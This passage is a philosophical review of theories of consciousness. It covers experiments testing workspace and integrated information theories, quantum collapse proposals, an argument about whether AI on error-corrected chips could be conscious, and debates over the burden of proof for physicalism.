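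The experiment also relied on the assumption that someone who looks straight at a clear picture and later remembers it has seen it. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a surprise memory test, which confirmed on this basis that they had been conscious of the pictures, including those irrelevant to their task. The assumption is reasonable, but zombie duplicates of the participants would have produced the same recordings and memory scores. The experiment could count against the theories because their supporters had committed themselves to claims about brain activity, some of which turned out to be false, but it couldn't show which of the activity that did occur was the experience of seeing a face.

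Ferrante and colleagues tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, because the mathematical or computational core of either theory is hard to test. Supporters could therefore change the location and keep the core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson is about the measurements, partly because other theories share the prediction about the prefrontal cortex. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, trace part of the difficulty to the theories having been built to explain different things.

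*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next tests of the same two theories, which will use mice and non-human primates. Researchers can record individual neurons much more freely in animals than in people. But animals can't say what they saw, so these experiments will depend even more on assumptions about which behaviour indicates experience.

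### Causes that the equations leave out

Kleiner and Hartmann want every theory of consciousness to state how experience comes to determine what people report. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2025), in *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, try to give it such a role without changing physics. They start from the fact that the equations of physics relate states to one another without labelling any of them as causes. For example, f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration, and anyone can rearrange it. But pushing an object changes its acceleration, whereas nobody can change the push by first changing the acceleration. To mark this asymmetry, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi borrow a symbol from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models and write

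a := f/m,

which means that force and mass determine acceleration. Unlike an equation, this statement can't be reversed. They call a description in terms of equations the physical stance and a description in terms of one-way relations the causal stance.

In their Dual-Laws Model, groups of neurons carry out mathematical functions. A higher-level process selects some of these functions and puts them in order, which creates an equation for the system to satisfy. The equation might require, for instance, that two operations give the same result in either order. The system's failure to satisfy it is an error:

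err := e_c(d),

where c is the selection, e_c is the error function it defines and d is an input. Feedback then adjusts the neurons and synapses to reduce the error. Because the selection determines the error and the error changes the neurons, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi say that the whole acts on its parts. They think consciousness requires this feedback and disappears when it stops.

Replacing ":=" with "=" turns the model into an ordinary physical system, in which earlier physical states determine all later ones. The model therefore doesn't break the laws of physics, but Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem still applies to it. Two versions of the model with the same physical states also have the same button presses, even if they differ in which states are causes. An experimenter could tell them apart only if they predicted different results for an intervention, such as blocking the feedback, and they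 would then differ in a physical event.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi acknowledge that such interventions are difficult in a real brain, and suggest building the mechanism in simulations or robots. This could show whether the mechanism controls behaviour as they expect, but not whether the robot felt anything. They remain agnostic about phenomenal qualities considered on their own.

### Looking for effects in the brain

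Theories that break closure avoid the theorem because they predict different physical events. The most direct test would be to look for these events in the brain. Goff expects that if whole brains have causal powers of their own, neuroscientists will eventually find functions that the brain's electrochemistry can't account for. If they found such functions only at the front of the brain, that would be powerful evidence that consciousness is located there.

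Brain scans are far too coarse to settle the question. Goff points out that one pixel of a functional MRI image covers millions of neurons, at least 22 billion synapses and about 220 kilometres of axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons. An ordinary-looking scan therefore rules out only large effects spread over many cells. When Goff wrote, researchers had mapped only about 70% of the connections in a maggot's brain, which he put at 10,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. They have since completed the map, but a wiring map shows which cells are connected, not whether known forces fully explain why they fire.

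Present physics describes living things successfully, and Kent takes this as evidence that any new effect of consciousness must be very subtle. He lists several more precise ways to look for such an effect, most of them in quantum physics.

### Interference and quantum computers

If consciousness quickly collapses superpositions, then large superpositions of conscious states should not last. Physicists can test for a superposition by looking for interference between its parts. Chalmers and McQueen note that experimenters have observed interference in molecules of about 2,000 atoms. This result refutes theories in which position, mass or charge is itself a form of consciousness that causes rapid collapse. It does not refute theories in which collapse is slow or only more complex systems are conscious, nor does it affect Russellian panpsychism in its usual form, which does not change the equations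 of physics.

Physicists have also built a quantum Fredkin gate, a circuit in which a control bit determines whether two other bits swap values. When the control bit is in a superposition, the other two are in a superposition of swapping and not swapping. The experiment's success excludes little, because the two bits have no feedback between them. Under integrated information theory, their phi is therefore probably zero, which would mean they have no experiences to be superposed.

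McQueen and colleagues have designed a quantum circuit for the swapping pair, which does have feedback. They call it Schrödinger's dyad. Element A starts as 0, and element B starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1. When they swap, the superposition moves to A:

(|00⟩ + |01⟩)/√2 → (|00⟩ + |10⟩)/√2.

The outputs then return to the inputs. One could build this by sending two photons around a loop of optical cable. In the version of integrated information theory that Chalmers and McQueen use, 00 and 10 are different experiences, so rapid collapse should destroy the interference.

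If the interference survived, physicists could reject the combination of that version with rapid collapse. They could not reject slow collapse, or a theory in which a system is conscious only if its phi exceeds some threshold. Nor could they reject the newest version of integrated information theory, which assigns the same experience to both states. McQueen and colleagues add that the number of terms in such a collapse law weakens the claim that it is easy to test. Without values for these terms, it is hard to know how fast the pair should collapse.

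A test on a person would be more informative, but Chalmers and McQueen call it "currently far-fetched". Experimenters would isolate someone from their surroundings, put them in a superposition of two experiences and look for interference. If they found it, consciousness probably does not cause collapse. Finding none would suggest that humans can collapse quantum states, though not necessarily because they are conscious. Simulating a brain in detail on a quantum computer might be more practical. Interference in the simulation would count against theories in which the brain's computational structure triggers collapse, but biological features missing from the simulation could still trigger it. Those features are especially hard to test, because many methods of isolating a system require temperatures too low for living tissue.

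Another of Kent's examples is a proposal by Hartmut Neven, Peter Read and Tobias Rees to search the outputs of quantum computers for departures from quantum theory. They take up William James's argument that experience must have effects. Finding no anomaly would limit the size of any effect in the machine tested. That result would be evidence about consciousness only if there were some reason to think the machine was conscious.

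### Bell experiments and caves

In a Bell experiment, physicists measure entangled particles at two distant sites and find correlations that no theory of local causes can explain. Kent's list includes proposed versions in which a person at each site directly observes the result. These would test the idea that nothing becomes definite until someone sees it, and that the effects of seeing it travel no faster than light. In ordinary Bell experiments, people look at the results long after the detectors have registered them, so a signal could pass between the sites before anyone looks and produce the correlations.

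If the observers were far enough apart, such a signal would not have time to pass between them. If a person takes a tenth of a second to see a result, the two sites must be more than 30,000 kilometres apart, over twice the diameter of the Earth. Seeing the usual correlations at that distance would exclude theories in which collapse requires an observer and then spreads no faster than light. It would not exclude Chalmers and McQueen's theory, in which collapse affects distant particles at once and produces the usual correlations.

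Most collapse experiments run so far concern theories that give consciousness no role, such as Pearle's. Some look for the energy that collapse tends to add to matter. Chalmers and McQueen mention a suggestion involving the Kubacher Kristallhöhle, a large cave in Germany that stays at 9°C all year. A lack of unexplained warming there would limit how much heat collapse could be producing. Experiments have now excluded most of the plausible collapse rates for the best-studied theories. Kent thinks it would seem "a little conspiratorial" if the true values were in the small remaining range, and considers these theories very likely wrong.

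These limits barely constrain theories in which consciousness causes collapse. If collapse happens only in conscious brains, there is no reason to expect it to cause warming in a cave. Chalmers and McQueen think it would be much harder to limit unexplained warming in conscious systems, though perhaps not impossible.

### If an effect turned up

A positive result would be a major discovery in physics, but it might not settle what caused the effect. Suppose superpositions collapsed whenever they reached a certain kind of brain activity, and this activity always came with experience. Chalmers and McQueen accept that no experiment could then show whether the experience or the brain activity caused the collapse. For people who already consider experience fundamental, they favor experience as the cause, because this would give it a causal role and mean that the basic law of collapse involves a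 basic property.

Physicists could instead state the law in terms of the brain activity alone. Closure would then hold again in the enlarged physics, and Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem would apply to any theories that agreed about the new physical events.

Kent has a credence of 0.2 that there are new laws connected with consciousness, and 0.15 that such laws exist and would allow "an effective consciousness meter". He apparently thinks, then, that there is a 75% chance of a meter if the laws exist. But anyone using the meter on an unfamiliar animal would still have to assume that the physical effect it detected always went with experience.

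### Chips that suppress every deviation

The idea that experience affects matter also has a consequence for artificial intelligence. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, call consciousness dynamically relevant if a conscious system develops differently from how physical theory alone predicts. Manufacturers design and test computer chips to make sure that they behave exactly as a computational theory specifies, and error correction suppresses deviations. If consciousness changed what a chip computed, these measures would prevent the change. Kleiner and Ludwig conclude that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems running on such chips are not conscious. They assume that:

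- chip design and testing prevent or suppress every effect that would change the computation;
- consciousness in an AI system would change the computation, if consciousness is dynamically relevant;
- AI systems run on chips of this kind;
- whether an AI system is conscious depends on its computation, not on physical details below that level.

Kleiner and Ludwig expect the faults in real chips to be mostly random, whereas any effects of consciousness should be systematic. They argue similarly that on chips that use random numbers, consciousness could influence individual outcomes but not their probabilities. They allow that quantum computers may be an exception, since testing them might leave room for consciousness to act if it is involved in quantum measurement. In their view, the problem with chips is that engineers force them to follow a formal theory in which consciousness plays no part,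 so the argument doesn't imply that deterministic systems can't be conscious.

Kleiner and Ludwig think there is a very good reason to accept that consciousness is dynamically relevant, because a button press can't be evidence of an experience unless it depends on that experience. They also claim that physicalists can accept dynamical relevance. A physicalist can say that the cook's pain makes a difference in the sense that, without it, the nerve activity would also have been absent and the hand would have stayed on the pan. This is enough for the button press to be evidence of pain. But the argument about chips requires a stronger claim, that the cook's nerves depart from what physics predicts given their present state. Physicalists who accept closure deny this, so the argument gives them no reason to think that an AI system running on ordinary chips could not be conscious.

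## Who bears the burden of proof

In a criminal court, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, and the accused goes free if the prosecution fails to make its case. Courts need this rule because they have to reach a verdict, but a person can always stay undecided about physicalism. Someone who says the other side bears the burden of proof is therefore claiming that their own view is the default before weighing the evidence, and that only a certain amount of evidence should shift it. They need to give reasons for both claims.

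The burden of proof can also differ from claim to claim. The dispute includes the claims that pain moves neurons, that a law of nature attaches pain to nerve activity, that pain is nerve activity, and that the known equations cover everything a brain does. Any of these could be false, so none of them is established just because the others lack proof.

### Starting from physics

Carroll treats physicalism as the default because people understand physics far better than they understand consciousness. Physicists have precise equations for the particles in a brain, while nobody knows in much detail what its roughly 100 billion neurons and 700 trillion connections do. Carroll thinks revising the best-understood part of the world to suit the least-understood part is "arguably the tail wagging the dog".

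The comparison is persuasive against anyone who wants new equations for electrons, but less so against Chalmers's added laws or Russellian panpsychism, which leave the equations unchanged. These views conflict with physicalism, which is a philosophical claim about the equations, and the accuracy of the equations doesn't make that claim more certain. The word "understand" also has two senses here. The cook doesn't understand how a burn comes to hurt but knows that it does, and opponents of physicalism start from that knowledge.

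Carroll also expects anyone who modifies the laws to supply equations that specify exactly how the dynamics change, and to say whether the change respects locality, symmetries, conservation laws and past experiments. This is a fair standard for a new theory, but too strict for the belief that one is needed. In 1896, Henri Becquerel discovered that uranium salts darken a wrapped photographic plate. Physicists were right to conclude that they had missed something, although they had no theory of the atomic nucleus until much later. But interactionists have no experimental result like Becquerel's, which makes their lack of equations a more serious weakness.

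Nobody can write down either Chalmers's dualist law L or Carroll's physicalist map C, both of which take the physical state of a brain and give an experience. A physicalist who asks for L should therefore expect to be asked for C. Carroll can answer that his map may be rough, like the map from atoms to tables, since nobody needs to specify exactly how many atoms make a table. A basic law of nature can't be rough in this way, so dualists have more to supply.

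Physicalists also argue that failing to see an explanation is no evidence that none exists. Goff argued in *Quantum Mechanics and Consciousness* that experience is a datum that any theory of reality must account for. A hostile reader replied that scientists don't understand turbulence well either, yet they don't claim that matter is made of whirlpools. Another reader answered that if nobody knows how consciousness arises, there is no reason to think that it emerges from complex brains.

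Ignorance alone supports neither side. Everyone agrees that the swirls in a river follow from the motion of the water, even when the calculation is too hard to do. But Chalmers argues that no calculation, however long, could yield a truth about pain, because it would yield only more structure and dynamics. Physicalists need to answer that argument, and they can't do so by pointing out that people are ignorant.

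### The comparison with life

In the LessWrong post *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness*, Rafael Harth presents an argument as many physicalists would put it: people have claimed that fire, intelligence and life were metaphysically special, "their success rate so far is 0%", and consciousness is just the next such case.

The strength of this argument depends on how many earlier cases there were and how closely they resemble this one. According to a rule of the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if all of *n* attempts have succeeded and one knows nothing else, the chance that the next will succeed is

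(n + 1)/(n + 2).

By Laplace's rule of succession, three successful explanations and no failures give a 4/5 chance that the next explanation will succeed, which leaves a 20% chance that consciousness is an exception. A hundred successes would leave about 1%. These numbers are only illustrations, and the rule assumes that the cases are alike in every way that matters.

Chalmers thinks doubts about explaining consciousness physically differ from the vitalists' doubts about life, because the vitalists doubted only that physical processes could perform the functions of living things. In 1891, Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete but smaller larva. He later argued, for example, that an organism can't be a machine, because half a machine doesn't rebuild itself into a whole one. His puzzle was about what the cells did, and biologists solved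 it by discovering that each cell carries a full set of genes and responds to signals from its neighbours. But if neuroscientists explained everything the brain does when someone is in pain, Chalmers thinks they would still have to explain why it hurts.

Physicalists can reply that the difference is clear only in hindsight. Before anyone understood cells, a vitalist might have insisted that being alive was something beyond growth and reproduction. Functionalists expect that once scientists have explained what pain does, the feeling that something is missing will fade in the same way, but nobody can check that prediction yet.

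The history of heat gives some reason to doubt that the past successes of physics show it can also explain experience. Physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules, but they treated the feeling of heat as an effect on the person and left it to the science of the mind. They did much the same with colour and sound. So some of these successes came after scientists had set aside the feelings that physicalists now have to explain.

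People without training in philosophy also treat the cases differently. In *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025), researchers asked participants the same questions about consciousness and digestion, which biologists understand well. Participants generally thought of digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness. The researchers warn against taking such beliefs at face value. Still, the result suggests that physicalists can't claim their default comes from common sense.

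### What the success of physics covers

Goff builds a general argument from cases like heat. In *Putting Consciousness First*, he traces the problem of consciousness to the philosophical foundations of science. The title of his book *Galileo's Error* refers to 1623, when Galileo wrote that the book of nature is written in the language of mathematics and placed tastes, smells and colours in the perceiver. According to Goff, physics is so useful because physicists describe only how things behave and ignore what those things are in themselves, so its success is no reason to expect the same method to explain experience.

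Goff's argument seems right about experience, but it doesn't extend to motion. The cook's tongue is a moving object, and physicists did not set aside the movement of objects. The success of physics therefore counts heavily against the view that pains change where particles go, but much less against extra psychophysical laws or the idea that matter has an inner nature.

Opponents also object that the completeness of physics is a substantive claim about every brain that has ever existed, so it can't be a default that needs no defence. Carroll agrees that nobody can be certain of it. But he points out that the Core Theory makes specific predictions for any particular brain, and says people must either accept those predictions or modify the theory, with "no third alternative".

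Aristotle's rule applies to the predictions themselves, but people can also remain undecided until neuroscientists know more, as Goff recommends on the question of strong emergence. Until then, it is reasonable to lean towards Carroll, because the equations have worked wherever physicists could test them within their range, and nobody has found an independent sign that they fail in brains.

### Being sure of pain

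Goff's main argument, which does not depend on gaps in neuroscience, is that people know with more certainty that they have experiences than they know any fact from observation or experiment. The philosopher Galen Strawson agrees, and considers the denial of consciousness by some twentieth-century thinkers the most remarkable episode in the history of ideas. If Goff and Strawson are right, the existence of experience is the default assumption, and theories have to fit it.

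Goff thinks consciousness is unique in science because the thing that needs explaining is not publicly observable. Scientists often posit things nobody can see, such as quarks, but they do so to explain things that everyone can see. Pain, by contrast, is hidden from everyone except the person who has it. The philosopher Matthias Michel suggested to Goff that dinosaurs are no different, since nobody can observe them now. Goff answers that the evidence for dinosaurs is entirely public, as anyone can look at the fossils.

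Chalmers turns this certainty into an argument modelled on one by G. E. Moore. In 1939, Moore answered sceptics about the external world by holding up his hands, because he was surer that he had hands than he was of any sceptic's premises. Chalmers's version is about illusionism:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If illusionism is true, nobody ever feels pain.
3. Therefore, illusionism is false.

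Identity theorists and functionalists can accept all of this, since they hold that pain is both real and physical. To extend the argument to every kind of physicalism, we would need the premise that nobody feels pain if physicalism is true, and few people are as sure of that premise as they are of their own pain.

Illusionists can deny premise 1, or accept it only if "feeling pain" means registering damage and wanting the state to stop. They can add that their theory predicts everyone will find the premise obvious, so its obviousness is not evidence against them. Chalmers answers that his evidence is the pain itself, not how obvious he finds the premise.

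Kammerer (2022), in *How can you be so sure?*, argues that defenders of the Moore-style argument cannot show that its crucial premise has the kind of support they need. Frankish, in *Not Disillusioned*, credits Dennett with a robust case for the opposing view, illusionism, as "the default theory of consciousness". Appealing to the burden of proof cannot settle the dispute when each side calls its own view the default.

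A more serious challenge to this certainty is a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining what causes it. Someone who learns that a thermometer is stuck at 21°C should stop trusting it, even if the room happens to be at 21°C. Applied to consciousness, the argument is:

1. Brain processes explain why people believe they are conscious, and would do so whether or not they were conscious.
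2. If a belief has an explanation of this kind, it is not justified.
3. Therefore, people's belief that they are conscious is not justified.

Premise 1 does not follow from the fact that an explanation never mentions consciousness. A physicist could describe atoms, light and neurons to explain why the cook believes there is a table in the kitchen, without using the word "table". The belief is still justified, because some of those atoms make up the table. Identity theorists can likewise say that the pain is part of the nerve activity in the explanation, and Russellian panpsychists can say that it belongs to the inner nature of that activity.

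Dualists who leave physics unchanged can't give this reply, because they think the same nerve activity could occur without the pain. They can appeal to acquaintance, but that still leaves the lucky coincidence that Chalmers admits. He now considers it more promising to look for a view in which consciousness helps produce people's intuitions about it. He also thinks neither illusionists nor their opponents have a fully satisfactory reply to the charge that their position is absurd.

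Explaining why people say that consciousness is puzzling may not settle the matter either. White argues in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier* that each of the main positions can account for such reports, and that nobody can choose between their accounts without presupposing one of the positions. If so, neuroscientists could trace every step that leads someone to say "that hurts" without debunking the belief that pain is a subjective experience.

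### The burden as odds

One can express a burden of proof as odds. Kent has bet the physicist Renato Renner that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. Renner has staked 100 cases of wine against Kent's one, which is a good bet for Renner only if the chance of that happening is below 1 in 101. If someone considers the standard theory 100 times as probable as its rival, a result would have to be 100 times as probable under the rival as under the standard theory to make the two equally credible.

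The general rule for comparing physicalism with a rival R, given evidence E, is

odds after E = odds before E × p(E | physicalism)/p(E | R).

The burden of proof is in the odds before E. The fraction measures how strongly the evidence should shift them.

If R is interactionism, public evidence can change the odds. For example, if past research had a 90% chance of revealing any mental force that existed but found none, the odds in favour of physicalism rise by a factor of ten. But if R leaves physics unchanged and the two theories match on every physical event, they predict the same brain recordings and the same words, as Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem implies. The fraction is then 1, so public evidence can't change the odds. Only private evidence remains, such as the cook's own knowledge of being in pain.

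Let E be "this burn hurts". Suppose that before considering E, the cook gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of physicalism over a dualism that only adds psychophysical laws, and that those laws make E certain. The table shows how the result depends on how probable E is if physicalism is true. The numbers are illustrative, and the last column assumes these are the only two theories.

| What the cook thinks about physicalism | Probability of E if physicalism is true | Odds for physicalism after E | Credence in physicalism |
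|---|---|---|---|
| Pain is a brain process, so the burn had to hurt | 1 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| A purely physical world would almost certainly contain no feelings | 0.01 | 0.09 to 1 | 0.08 |
| Each of these opinions is equally likely to be right | 0.505 | about 4.5 to 1 | 0.82 |

At these starting odds, physicalism remains more probable unless the probability of E under physicalism is below 1/9. An illusionist would reject this calculation because they deny that E is a datum. On their view, the only datum is the cook's judgment that the burn hurts, which is equally probable under both theories, so the odds stay at 9 to 1.

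Dualists also can't assume that their theory made E certain, because the extra laws might have linked burns to pleasure, or to no feeling at all. If a burn had only a 1/2 chance of hurting on their theory, the odds for physicalism after E double in every row. The credence in physicalism is then 0.95 in the first row but still only 0.15 in the second.

The starting odds are open to dispute too. Physicalists usually defend theirs by appealing to simplicity, since they need no extra laws. For comparing theories in cosmology, Kent recommends measuring simplicity by adding the length of each theory to the length of the data as described with the theory's help, and preferring the theory with the smallest total. If each extra bit halves a theory's initial probability, a psychophysical law that takes ten bits to state starts with odds of 1,024 to 1 against it.

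Applying this method to consciousness brings back the same disagreement. If the data consist only of public records, the psychophysical law makes the theory longer and predicts nothing new. If the data include feelings, the law may be worth its length because it predicts them. A physicalist who thinks nobody can deduce the feelings from physics would then have to state which brain processes are which feelings, and that could take as many bits as the law. Papineau would say that these identities add no facts about the world, but a complete description would still have to include them. So simplicity clearly favours physicalism only if the feelings follow from physics or are not among the data.

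### Two camps

Much of the frustration in these debates comes from disagreement about what the data are. Harth thinks that people's intuitions about consciousness fall into two camps. Both camps agree that if John says he has a headache, we need to explain why he said so, because he might only want to be left alone. People in the first camp treat their own reports in nearly the same way, as products of a brain that can be wrong. But people in the second camp think that when they have a headache themselves, they need to explain the headache.

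In a dialogue Harth made up, someone from the second camp asks, "Do you have experience or not?" The other person replies that they have internal representations and some access to them, and that the questioner will have to decide whether that counts as experience. They can't agree on what the question means, though neither is being evasive.

Mitchell Porter's argument about colour led to an exchange of this kind on LessWrong. One opponent thought that colour could be an arrangement of particles, and wanted to judge hypotheses by formal rules that give longer ones a lower probability. Porter asked what formal basis the opponent had for thinking that anything exists, or for believing that they had experienced blueness. The opponent refused to consider Porter's writing on consciousness any further until Porter had studied formal epistemology.

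The opponent was defending physicalism's starting odds, while Porter was pointing to evidence that seemed almost impossible if physicalism were true. Each could have been right without answering the other. Porter had suggested diagramming every premise and inference to find where they diverged, but doubted that it was necessary, and nobody drew the diagram.

Kent thinks many people join a camp early in their intellectual life and then see whatever the other camp says as an elementary mistake. Harth estimates that attempts to convert people to the other camp succeed "around 0% of the time". One reader of Harth's post suggested that some people have private feelings and others don't. Another thought that everyone has them but some people feel no need for a special explanation.

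The camps do not correspond exactly to physicalism and its rivals. Harth's second camp includes people who think nothing happens outside the laws of physics. An identity theorist, for example, can treat pain as a datum, as that camp does, and still hold that pain is a brain process. Even if everyone joined the second camp, they would still have to decide how probable pain is if physicalism is true.

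### How opinion divides

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, about 23% of those invited. The table uses figures from PhilPapers' *Survey Results* to show the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Some totals exceed 100% because people could choose more than one answer. The "hard problem" is Chalmers's name for the problem of explaining why brain processes come with experience.

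| Question | Answers | People who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1%, other 16.6% | 1,733 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.6%, eliminativism (the denial that consciousness exists) 4.5%, other 29.1% | 1,020 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4%, no 29.8%, other 8.0% | 998 |
| Zombies | Conceivable but not possible 36.5%, possible 24.4%, inconceivable 16.4%, other 24.2% | 1,610 |

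Physicalism had only a narrow majority (51.9%), as the title *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2021) indicates. Many physicalists also seem to accept the hard problem, which 62.4% of respondents accepted. If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least 14% must accept both, because the percentages add up to about 114%. The most popular answer about zombies was the physicalist reply that Chalmers considers committed to a "strong necessity" found nowhere else. Harth mentions Chalmers's informal estimate that about two thirds of people belong to something like the second camp, which is close to the 62.4% who accepted the hard problem.

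Specialists may be less inclined to physicalism. The NEH Institute's *Philosophy by Democracy* reports a poll of 28 people at a summer institute on consciousness. Seven said materialism about consciousness was true and eight said it was false. Of the 13 agnostics, seven leaned against materialism and one leaned towards it. This is thin evidence, since the group was small and included Chalmers.

Neither result makes one view the default, since philosophers could be collectively wrong. But with opinion this divided, starting odds of 1,000 to 1 for either side are hard to justify. Kent argues that when thoughtful people disagree so radically and every position has problems, a rational person should spread their credence more widely.

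Kent gives a credence of 0.2 to new evolution laws connected with consciousness, slightly below the 0.25 he gives to gravity not being quantum. He thinks James's argument and the arguments for panpsychism and dualism suggest new dynamical laws, while the arguments for epiphenomenalism and illusionism, and the success of present physics when applied to living things, suggest the opposite. He also notes, in favour of new laws, that scientists have tended to be overconfident in the theories of their time.

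This list probably makes the case for new dynamics look stronger than it is. Russellian panpsychists and dualists who add only psychophysical laws both keep the existing equations, so an argument for either view need not support new dynamics. Someone whose credence in physicalism is below 0.5 could still reasonably have a credence well below 0.2 in laws that change how matter moves.
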